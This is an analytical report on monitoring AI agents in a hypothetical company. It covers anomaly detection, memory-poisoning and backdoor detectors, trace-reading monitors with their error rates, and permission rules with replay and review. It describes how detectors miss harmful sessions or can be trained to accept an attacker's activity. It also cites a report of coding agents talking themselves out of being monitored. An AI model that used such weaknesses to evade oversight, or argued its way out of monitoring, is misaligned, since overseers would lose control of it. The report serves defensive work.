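Some unusual work is harmless. Suppose a regulator asks TechCorp for records for the first time in three years. An agent in the legal department reads thousands of contracts, exports them and emails them to an outside law firm. Every step is rare, so the session gets a very high anomaly score, even though the agent is doing what the company wants. Raising the threshold would prevent this alarm, but it would also prevent an alarm if a thief took the same contracts. Collecting more records of past activity helps with monthly tasks, but not much with tasks that come up every three years.

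Other harmful sessions consist entirely of usual steps. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies agents that keep notes between tasks. An attacker can tamper with these notes to make the agent send data out. In such an attack, the agent recalls something from memory and then sends an email, just as it would to look up a deadline and remind its team. Only the recipient differs, and the study's detector ignored recipients by design. It flagged 41.2% of 4,160 harmless sessions across 13 models. Including the recipient would help when the address is new to the company, but not when an agent sends one regular customer's contract to another regular customer.

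A baseline can also already include the harm. Suppose a finance agent has attached the full payroll file to its weekly report to an outside bookkeeper since before TechCorp began keeping records. No attacker is involved, and the detector treats the attachment as normal. It might raise an alarm the first week the agent leaves the file out.

A few bad records are enough to do this. In the earlier example with 1,000 recorded calls after a database query, an outside email scored 10 bits because it had never happened. If 3 of the 1,000 had been unnoticed leaks by email, the score would have been just under 8 bits, and the next leak would have fallen below the alarm threshold. Axelsson mentions that an attacker can do this deliberately by gradually training the detector to treat his activity as ordinary. A baseline that updates automatically makes this easier.

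A new model, tool or kind of task can make a baseline obsolete. On the day TechCorp moves from Jira to another issue tracker, for example, the detector may flag most of the engineering department's work.

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, measured this failure, though again in supervised detectors. The study used 1,198 traces from six language models to train and test classifiers that recognise agents with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. The classifiers were 92.7% accurate on the model they had trained on and 49.2% accurate on the others. Half the traces were harmless, so 49.2% is no better than guessing. The timing of an agent's steps differed most between models, while the patterns in their order were more stable. Accuracy recovered to 90.6% when the classifier was also given the model's name, but the company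 would presumably need training data from each new model before it could rely on the detector.

New tools can also cause false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, replacing all the tool names in the test with a symbol for "unknown" raised the false positive rate of a detector that reads sequences of tools from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. New tasks that used familiar tools made no clear difference to how well the detectors ranked sessions. These results suggest that companies have more reason to worry about new tools than about new tasks for existing ones.

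### Sommer and Paxson's case against anomaly detection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why so few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detection on their networks despite extensive research on it. They argue mainly that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. An anomaly detector has only examples of normal activity. It can treat everything else as suspicious only if those examples cover nearly everything normal, and in an open network they never do.

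They gave several more specific reasons. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Good training data are scarce. Network traffic varies enormously, even within one organisation. An alarm identifies unusual traffic but not what the traffic means for the organisation, a problem they called the semantic gap. Sound evaluation is difficult, partly because organisations rarely share their records.

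The argument about variety is weakest for agents with narrow tasks. The clinic agent in the TraceAegis tests does only a few things, and with the best language model the system flagged only about 3% of its harmless traces. That is low compared with many of the figures above, but 3% of 100,000 sessions is still 3,000 false alarms. An office agent that receives a different request every time is much more like an open network.

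Records of normal behaviour are also easier to obtain for agents than for employees, because a company can run an agent through thousands of routine tasks in a test environment overnight. But those runs cover only the tasks somebody thought to include, and records of real harm remain scarce.

The semantic gap is narrower for agents because a trace contains the user's request and often the agent's own account of what it is doing. A reviewer can therefore see that the exported contracts were for a regulator. But the gap remains, because the account may be wrong and the request may come from somebody with a stolen password. The trace may also lack facts about TechCorp, such as whether that law firm is supposed to receive the contracts.

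The arguments about the consequences of errors and about evaluation apply fully to agents. In the benchmark that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used, a detector based on word frequencies separated attacks from harmless sessions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* traced this result to the templates used to generate the data. For example, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of the harmless training sessions but under 5% of the attacked ones. On sessions from AgentDojo, the same detector did no better than chance.

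Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep the scope of anomaly detection narrow and to be clear about which attacks they wanted to find. For agents, this means building a separate baseline for each narrow job. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends this too. It suggests tracking the volume of outgoing email for a customer support agent and the commands executed for a coding agent, because a generic threshold would cause false alarms or misses.

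### Models that read the whole trace

Some newer products use a language model to judge from the trace whether the agent has behaved acceptably. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes one in which statistical methods and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer analyzes those sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation, and another examines individual tool calls. The threat categories include tool misuse, privilege abuse, and "rogue agents", which abandon their declared role or deviate from their instructions.

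Despite the product's name, only the initial filter resembles statistical anomaly detection. The model that writes the verdicts checks each session against Google's threat categories and would have no standard to apply without them. That standard works more like a named-combination rule with very broad categories. The model can flag a customer service agent that starts reading source code, even if nobody wrote a rule about that combination, because the standard covers agents that abandon their role.

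However, the statistical filter passes only some sessions to the later layers, so a harmful session made up of ordinary steps may never reach the model that could have recognised it. The overview gives no error rates for any layer.

Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis, described a similar product in October 2026 and published its own figures on the results. A small model screens each trace, and a more capable one then assesses the flagged traces using context such as the user's role and what testing the company has authorised. In a trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems, the product initially found risky activity for every participant, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. On about 12,000 traces from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One was a real case in which an agent had terminated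 a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like mapping a network.

One real case in three is far better than 9 in 1,009, and the harm was not the kind of data leak that most combination rules describe. But Snowflake counted flagged people rather than flagged sessions, so we cannot convert the result into a false positive rate. Snowflake also does not say how many harmful sessions the product missed, although three other models reviewed every trace and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. Snowflake says the product processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36.

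Adding a second stage of review can in principle solve much of the base-rate problem. Suppose a model reviews TechCorp's 1,009 alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About 18 alarms remain, 8 of them real. This works only if the model's mistakes are largely independent of the detector's. If both wrongly flag the regulator's request, that false alarm will remain.

Independent tests suggest that an error rate of 1% is optimistic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions from Meta. It has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and decide whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. The researchers used the same instructions with two models on two benchmarks:

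| Model reading the trace | AgentDojo: attacks flagged | AgentDojo: harmless flagged | AgentDrift: attacks flagged | AgentDrift: harmless flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 87.4% | 31.3% |

Claude flagged far fewer harmless sessions than Llama on AgentDojo, but more on AgentDrift. A company that chose its model from either benchmark could easily choose the wrong one for its own agents. The monitor was not trained on either benchmark, yet it ranked AgentDojo sessions well with both models, while every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. This is good evidence that a broad standard carries over to new settings better than learned examples do. However, Meta had evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo, so the AgentDojo results may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

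The wording of the standard also determines which harms the model will detect. AlignmentCheck checks for goals that the user did not set, so it might well miss an agent emailing the wrong attachment while trying to do what the user asked. Liu tested a language model that reads single tool outputs, with instructions to judge whether the text tried to get the assistant to do something the user had not requested. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 61% and 69% of attacks involving code, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. Liu did not try other wordings. A broader question might have caught more of these attacks, probably with more false alarms.

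### Which response each signal justifies

When an agent breaches a combination rule, the software should normally block the action. The people who wrote the rule have already decided they would rather forbid that combination than risk the harm, so the software doesn't need to estimate whether this session is harmful. This assumes the rule's writers know roughly how much harmless work it will stop. Rules as broad as the five that Kekatos and colleagues tested are better suited to selecting sessions for review.

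An unusual score comes with no such decision. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that stopping the agent would prevent, and C the cost of interrupting a harmless session. Interrupting is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

With p at 0.89%, L has to be at least 111 times C. If a pause takes five minutes of somebody's time, it is worthwhile for any harm that would take more than about nine hours to repair. A wrong entry in the issue tracker will rarely do that much harm, but sending a customer database to a stranger easily does. Ending the session and making the user start again might take an hour instead of five minutes, so the harm would have to be twelve times as large to justify it.

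A pause or a later review is therefore the right response to most alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues similarly that, with human users, acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead.

If an agent with an unusual score proposes an irreversible action, such as deleting a table, paying a new supplier or emailing files outside the company, the enforcement point should hold the action until a person approves it. The agent can continue with reversible steps in the meantime. If nobody is available to review the action in time, refusing it is usually safer than allowing it. Holding an action requires a score before it takes effect, which Google's product does not provide because it analyses sessions outside the live workflow. The email may already have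 gone by the time the product produces a verdict, and the company can then only stop later actions.

AWS goes further, recommending that when an anomaly exceeds a set level of severity, software should save the agent's state, revoke its credentials and notify the systems that depend on it, without waiting for a person. AWS argues that the agent may otherwise keep running for hours until somebody responds. This is a strong argument when the agent can do irreversible damage quickly and no reviewer is on duty. But if severity only measured how unusual the behaviour was, TechCorp would revoke credentials for about 1,000 harmless sessions to stop 9 harmful ones, and an agent that loses access halfway through moving records may leave them in a worse state than before. The severity level should therefore also reflect how much damage the agent could do. AWS includes a manual override and advises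 requiring more than one person to approve an agent's return to work.

A company should treat a trace-reading model's verdict like an unusual score until it has measured the model's errors on the company's own sessions. The model's written explanation can speed up review, but it can be convincing even when the alarm is false. When a reviewer confirms that an alarm was real, the company can write a new rule describing that route to harm.

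## Revising the rules from records of what agents did

When a reviewer confirms an alarm, the company learns about one gap in its rules. Other gaps are hidden in sessions that raised no alarm, so somebody has to read some of those too.

### How a rule set goes out of date

TechCorp's rules can get worse without anyone editing them. Its two rules let 20,480 of the 32,768 possible sets of permissions pass. Suppose TechCorp connects its agents to a service that texts customers and adds a sixteenth permission for it. The number of possible sets doubles, and the number that pass also doubles to 40,960. One of the new sets combines `database_read` with text messages, which allows the kind of leak that the rule about outside email was supposed to prevent.

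A new model can have a similar effect with the old tools if it is more likely to look something up in one system and act on it in another. New work can also have this effect. If Customer Success starts handling refunds, its agents will begin to combine tools that they previously used in separate tasks.

This is hard to detect from the logs. If the rule about the database and outside email has not fired for a year, agents may never have tried to send customer data out, or they may have been sending it by text message the whole time, which the rule does not cover.

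Neither of TechCorp's rules mentions the pair `salesforce_read` and `email_send_external`, so it is a gap of this kind. Suppose TechCorp decides to find out how its agents have been using the pair.

### Twelve fields in a trace

Reviewers first have to check that the traces contain enough to tell a harmful session from a harmless one. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every recorded event. Here they are for an email that an agent sends after looking up a customer's account, with the two state fields in one row:

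| Field | What it records | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `timestamp` | When the event happened | Four minutes after the lookup |
| `actor` | Who or what acted | A Customer Success agent |
| `tool` | The tool involved | The email tool |
| `action` | What the tool did | Sent a message |
| `object` | What the action affected or used | The customer's contract |
| `recipient` | Who received something | The address on the email |
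| `source` | Where a value came from | The Salesforce lookup that returned the address |
| `approval_id` | The approval that covers the action | None |
| `session_id` | The session the event belongs to | The session that also contains the lookup |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The state of the system before and after | Unsent, then sent |
| `trust_domain` | How far to trust the origin of the data | Salesforce is internal, the customer's email is not |

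If TechCorp logs only tool names, reviewers cannot examine this pair any further, because every session appears in the log as a lookup followed by an email. They need the `recipient` and `object` fields to distinguish a contract sent to its owner from one sent to a stranger.

Kekatos and colleagues ran their replays on benchmarks that lack much of this information. They could recover a recipient or payee in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC chains, and no benchmark had real timestamps or a structured record of the system's state. They argue that recording the fields would take little effort, since the software has all of them when an agent calls a tool. That seems right for most of them, although a company's tools may need extra work before they report their state in a usable form. Detailed traces also contain customer data, so TechCorp has to restrict which people and agents can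 read them.

The software should fill in `source` from its own record of which lookup returned a value, because text in an email can look just like an entry in a customer directory. When Kekatos and colleagues tied each trusted value to a lookup the agent had made, their rules became harder to mislead and still flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs.

### Listing combinations and choosing what to read

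TechCorp draws 2,000 sessions at random from last quarter, and software lists the permissions the agent used in each. Permissions used are more informative here than permissions held, because agents often hold permissions they don't need. The software then removes every pair that a rule already covers. Fifteen permissions form 105 pairs and TechCorp's rules cover two, which leaves 103 to look for. Suppose `salesforce_read` and `email_send_external` occur together in 140 sessions, or 7%.

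The reviewers don't have time to read all 2,000 sessions, so they choose from three groups. They read rare combinations because these include routes nobody has considered. They read common ones because a harm that occurs in a small share of them can still happen every week, and because people tend to stop questioning routine work. They also read near misses, which differ from a forbidden combination in one respect. The Salesforce pair is common. It is also a near miss, because replacing `salesforce_read` with `database_read` would break a rule.

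Anomaly scores can help reviewers choose rare sessions, but would probably rank these 140 near the bottom. Within each group, the reviewers should choose at random. If they pick the sessions that look most suspicious, they may find more harm, but they cannot estimate how common it is.

The number of sessions reviewers read also matters. If 5% of the sessions with this pair are harmful, reviewers who read 20 of them have about a 36% chance of seeing no harm (0.95^20). Reading 60 lowers that chance to below 5% and takes five hours at five minutes per session.

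### Estimating how many combinations are still unseen

The same 2,000 sessions can be used to estimate how much the review has not yet covered. For this, TechCorp counts the full set of permissions each session used, so that each session belongs to exactly one set. Suppose 60 sets appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next session uses a set absent from the sample is then

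f₁ / n = 60 / 2,000 = 3%

where f₁ is the number of sets that appeared exactly once and n is the number of sessions. Alan Turing developed the method while working on Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to I. J. Good, who later published it.

TechCorp can use the sessions it has recorded to estimate how often new sessions will have sets it hasn't seen. Suppose it removes each session in turn from the sample of 2,000 and checks whether that session's set occurs in the other 1,999. For exactly 60 sessions, it does not. Each of those 60 would have had an unseen set if it had come last, so about 3% of new sessions should have one too.

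This reasoning assumes that sessions are independent and that old and new sessions come from the same mix of work. It assumes nothing about how common the different sets are, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out. If TechCorp counted pairs instead of full sets, one session could contain several new pairs, and the same formula would estimate the average number of new pairs per session.

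Most new sets will be harmless, as when an agent reads Jira and Slack and then exports a file for the first time, so the 3% is not a probability of harm. The estimate also misses new uses of a familiar set. If an agent starts using `salesforce_read` and `email_send_external` to send contracts to strangers, f₁ does not increase.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on large numbers of generated inputs. He borrowed the idea from ecologists, who use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, a species might be a path through the program. Böhme showed that if no input has exposed an error so far, the estimated probability that the next input takes a new path is also an upper bound on the probability that it exposes an error.

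This bound is hard to apply to agents because it requires a tool that recognises the errors in question whenever they occur. Software can recognise many crashes, but somebody has to read the email to notice that a contract went to the wrong customer. TechCorp could use the bound only if people had judged all 2,000 sessions and found no harm. If the sessions were chosen independently, that result would imply a rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, which is well below 3%.

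Böhme tested his methods on six programs in 8.2 months of fuzzing. The methods were reasonably accurate even though the fuzzer, AFL, changes the inputs it generates as it makes discoveries. But after AFL had spent ten minutes on an image-processing library, a related formula predicted that the share of program statements it had run would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, and the share rose to 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to a change in the inputs AFL was generating.

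An agent's behavior may change just as abruptly when it gets a new model. TechCorp can use the 3% figure to check for such changes. At most about 15 of the next 500 sessions should have sets absent from the original sample. If 40 do, the work or the agent has probably changed, and TechCorp should start a review before the next scheduled one.

### Judging sixty emails

Two reviewers independently read 60 of the 140 sessions and answered specific questions, including whose record the agent opened, who received the email, and whether the user had asked for that person to have it. In 59 sessions, a customer received an answer about his own account. In the remaining session, the agent sent a customer the renewal terms of another customer with a similar company name.

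No attacker was involved, and nobody had complained. One case in 60 is about 1.7%, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 0.1% to about 9%. The case still shows that the harm is real, and with about 100,000 sessions a quarter, the harm may happen several times a week.

Specific questions matter because reviewers make mistakes. Noyan had one expert label the permissions needed for 60 of the invented TechCorp tasks and compared the labels with a language model's. The expert and the model disagreed on 20 tasks. After reviewing these, the expert attributed 10 to human error and 8 to model error, and found 2 ambiguous. This split is uncertain because the expert was judging their own labels.

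Vaguer questions produced more disagreement. When Noyan's expert and the model rated each task's sensitivity as low, medium or high, they agreed on only 60% of the tasks. If TechCorp asked its reviewers whether an email was "sensitive", they would probably disagree about many of the harmless ones too. They could much more easily determine whether the recipient works for the customer whose contract is attached.

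### Writing the rule and replaying it

Forbidding the pair outright would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have stopped the other 59 sessions. The reviewers found something more specific to forbid:

deny an email to r if the session has read the record of account c, r is not a listed contact of c, and no approval names both c and r

The approval has to name the account and the recipient, just as an approval to delete has to name the file. Kekatos and colleagues propose the same for payments, where an approval would apply to one payee and one amount. TechCorp's agents can read Salesforce but have no permission to change it, so they cannot stop the rule from firing by adding a stranger to its contacts.

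The rule is still stricter than necessary. If an agent reads two customers' records in one session and then emails the first customer, the software denies the email because the recipient is not a contact of the second. TechCorp can have agents handle one customer per session, or accept more requests for approval. The rule also misses some harms, such as an agent sending a customer TechCorp's private notes about that customer's own account.

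TechCorp then runs the rule on traces that the reviewers did not use to write it. It has only one real harmful trace, which the rule was designed to catch. It can make more by copying harmless sessions and replacing the recipient with a contact from another company. These copies test whether the software reads the contact list correctly, but they don't show that the rule covers other kinds of harm.

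For harmless traces, TechCorp needs a larger sample. Suppose the rule fires on none of 600 harmless sessions. If its true false positive rate were f, the probability of this result would be (1 − f)^600. Setting that equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − f)^600 = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.5%

This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent and a random sample of the harmless sessions the rule will later apply to, and that nobody adjusted the rule after looking at them. If the 600 sessions come from agents repeating 30 routine tasks 20 times each, they contain much less information than 600 sessions of different tasks.

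The false positive rate below 0.5% covers all harmless sessions. Only about 7% of sessions use the Salesforce pair, so the rule could have fired on only about 42 of the 600. For sessions that do use the pair, the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 7%, which Customer Success would certainly notice. To find out how often the rule would interrupt those sessions, TechCorp should replay it on 600 of them.

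Software for such replays already exists. ai-tool-guard's *Policy*, the documentation for a library that checks tool calls, describes a function that runs a set of rules over recorded calls without executing any tool. The function counts how many calls the rules would allow, deny or send for approval, and lists the calls they would stop. Each recorded call has fields only for the tool's name, its arguments and details about the user, but a rule about a combination also needs the earlier calls in the session. TechCorp would have to supply that history another way, such as in the user details.

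A replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have gotten approval and finished the task, or tried another way to do it. Kekatos and colleagues therefore describe an alarm in a replay as only a potential block.

### Observe-only mode and enforcement

In observe-only mode, software evaluates the rules on live sessions and logs the results but blocks nothing. In Noyan's design, the agent receives all the permissions its department may hold, and the software records an event whenever the agent uses a tool that the full system would have denied. Noyan compares this with SELinux, a Linux security system that can also log violations without preventing them.

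The advantage over a replay is that the sessions are new, so they include the current model, tools and requests, as well as any faults in how the rule connects to TechCorp's systems. A replay from stored data would not reveal, for example, that the software may treat every customer as a stranger if Salesforce takes too long to return a contact list.

Suppose TechCorp runs the new rule in observe-only mode for a week, and its agents complete about 7,700 sessions in that time. The software logs 14 emails that the rule would have denied. Nine went to the wrong customer. The other five were legitimate emails to customers' outside lawyers and a reseller, none of whom were on the contact lists.

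Nine customers' details also reached other customers that week, because observe-only mode doesn't prevent anything. TechCorp should therefore keep this mode short when the review has already found real harm. If the harm is serious and irreversible, TechCorp should skip the mode and have a person approve the flagged actions from the start, even if that means more interruptions. Observe-only mode is most useful for broad rules, where the main worry is how much legitimate work they would stop.

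Because of the five legitimate emails, TechCorp changes the verdict from "deny" to "ask a human". At about 14 requests a week, people can realistically check each one. The software shows the approver the account name next to the recipient's address, because the original mistake involved two similar names. TechCorp then enforces the rule, first for one team and later for the whole department, and keeps counting refusals and approvals. If approvers accept every request for months, either the rule is too broad or they have stopped reading the requests, and someone needs to find out which.

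### Retiring rules that no longer do anything

Every review adds rules, and old rules can make the rest harder to understand. ai-tool-guard gives each rule an identifier and records which rules matched each call, so it is easy to count how often each has fired. But a count of zero is not enough reason to delete a rule.

TechCorp can test a rule that hasn't fired by giving the software a made-up call that should set it off. If nothing happens, the rule is broken, perhaps because somebody renamed a tool. If the rule fires, it still works, and TechCorp has to decide whether the harm it was written to prevent is still possible. A rule against deleting backups should stay even if no agent has ever tried it, because the rule takes almost no effort to keep and one deletion could be disastrous.

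Suppose TechCorp later moves its customer records from Salesforce to another system. The new rule will never fire again, because no agent will use `salesforce_read`. TechCorp should not delete it just because it is unused, since the same mix-up can happen with the new system. It should first write and test an equivalent rule for the new permission, then retire the Salesforce rule only once agents can no longer reach Salesforce.

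TechCorp should also review its rules whenever it changes the model, adds a tool, expands a department's permissions or gives agents a new kind of work. The 3% and 0.5% figures describe the agents and tasks in the sample, so neither remains reliable after such a change. A quarterly review is still worthwhile, because work can also change gradually without anyone noticing.

### Evidence that reviews find gaps

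Noyan's revision of TechCorp's permission lists is the closest published example of part of this procedure. Noyan reviewed each of the 46 cases in which an invented task needed a permission that its department could not have, and made five changes. Three expanded the lists:

- Engineering, Security, and Data and Analytics received `email_read`.
- Data and Analytics also received `http_request`.
- Finance received `jira_read` and `jira_write`.

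The other two changes clarified the policy without adding permissions. One directed agents to query customer records in the data warehouse with `database_read` instead of using `salesforce_read`. The other sent the legal department's requests for personal data through Data and Analytics. A language model then generated new tasks from the revised policy, and violations fell from 46 to 3.

The original 46 violations exposed real omissions, but the drop to 3 is weaker evidence that the revision worked. The model wrote the second set of tasks after receiving the revised policy, so some violations may have disappeared because the new tasks were written to fit it. An independent test would use requests from people who had not read the policy.

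The count also measures only whether the lists were too restrictive. The changes gave Data and Analytics both `email_read` and `http_request`, which together can supply the whole lethal trifecta, and neither combination rule forbids the pair. This is a strong reason to list the new combinations of permissions after every expansion, even when each added permission is justified.

If Customer Success followed the instruction to use `database_read` for customer records, the existing rule would withhold outside email from any agent that opened a customer's record. That would prevent the mix-up, but it would also stop agents from answering customers.

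Anthropic has built tools that automatically group much larger collections of sessions. Clio, which the company described in December 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations and then groups similar summaries, so analysts can look for patterns without deciding beforehand what to search for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke its rules even though no individual conversation did.

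In February 2025 Anthropic described a related method, hierarchical summarisation, for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, partly so that reviewers can notice misuse that nobody foresaw or that is visible only across many interactions. The spam network shows that grouping can reveal an unexpected pattern, but one success doesn't show how many patterns go unnoticed. Summaries can also omit the detail that distinguishes a harmful session from a harmless one. For example, "The agent emailed a customer about a renewal" describes both the 59 harmless sessions and the one that went wrong.

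OpenAI has also revised its safeguards after problems in use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, reports that limited internal use of a model revealed failures that evaluations had missed, and that the company turned these into new evaluations and safeguards. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a separate agent that approves or denies other agents' actions when they cross a set boundary. OpenAI gave Auto-review more specific instructions in October after two internal incidents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). These are OpenAI's accounts of its own systems, but they support the view that testing before release does not find every problem.

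### Logs and reviews in NIST guidance and the EU AI Act

SP 800-53 (fifth revision, 2020) is a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AU-6 calls for organisations to review their logs for inappropriate or unusual activity at a frequency they choose, and to adjust the level of review when the risk changes. Federal agencies use the catalogue to secure their systems, while most private companies can decide whether to follow it. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) recommends monitoring AI systems after deployment and planning how to manage changes to them.

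The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

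An agent that answers questions about software contracts would usually not count as high-risk, so TechCorp could probably run its Customer Success agents without these logs. Six months is also short for this kind of review, because a combination that occurs only when the company closes its annual accounts may be gone from the logs before anyone looks for it.

These requirements ensure at most that a company has records and that someone monitors the system. They do not require reviewers to list the combinations that no rule covers, or to test a new rule on harmless sessions before enforcing it.

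### Harm that a review finds too late

TechCorp found the mix-up only after it had sent one customer's terms to another. A review can prevent the same harm from happening again, but only after somebody has suffered it once. That is an acceptable way to learn about a wrong entry in Jira, but not about the deletion of a database that has no backup.

Reviewers also depend on what the software logged. If a program opens a network connection that the enforcement point cannot observe, the session will go on the list as ordinary programming, and reading more traces will not reveal the connection. To find such gaps, somebody has to compare the traces with an independent record, such as the company's network logs.

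Past behaviour can mislead reviewers as well as anomaly detectors. Suppose TechCorp's staff have always copied a reseller on customers' contracts without the customers' consent. Reviewers who see this in dozens of sessions may conclude it is normal and add the reseller to the list of approved recipients. Reviewers should check common practices against what the company has promised its customers, and ask somebody outside the department to judge some of the sessions.

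To prevent irreversible harm, the company has to limit access before it has seen anything go wrong. As Noyan writes, "A credential that does not exist in an agent's context cannot be misused." TechCorp could replace the general permission to send outside email with a tool that replies only to the customer who opened the request. The agent could still quote the wrong contract to that customer, but it could not send a thousand contracts to a stranger, even if nobody had anticipated why it might try. Where even one mistake would do too much harm, the agent can draft the email and let a person send it.
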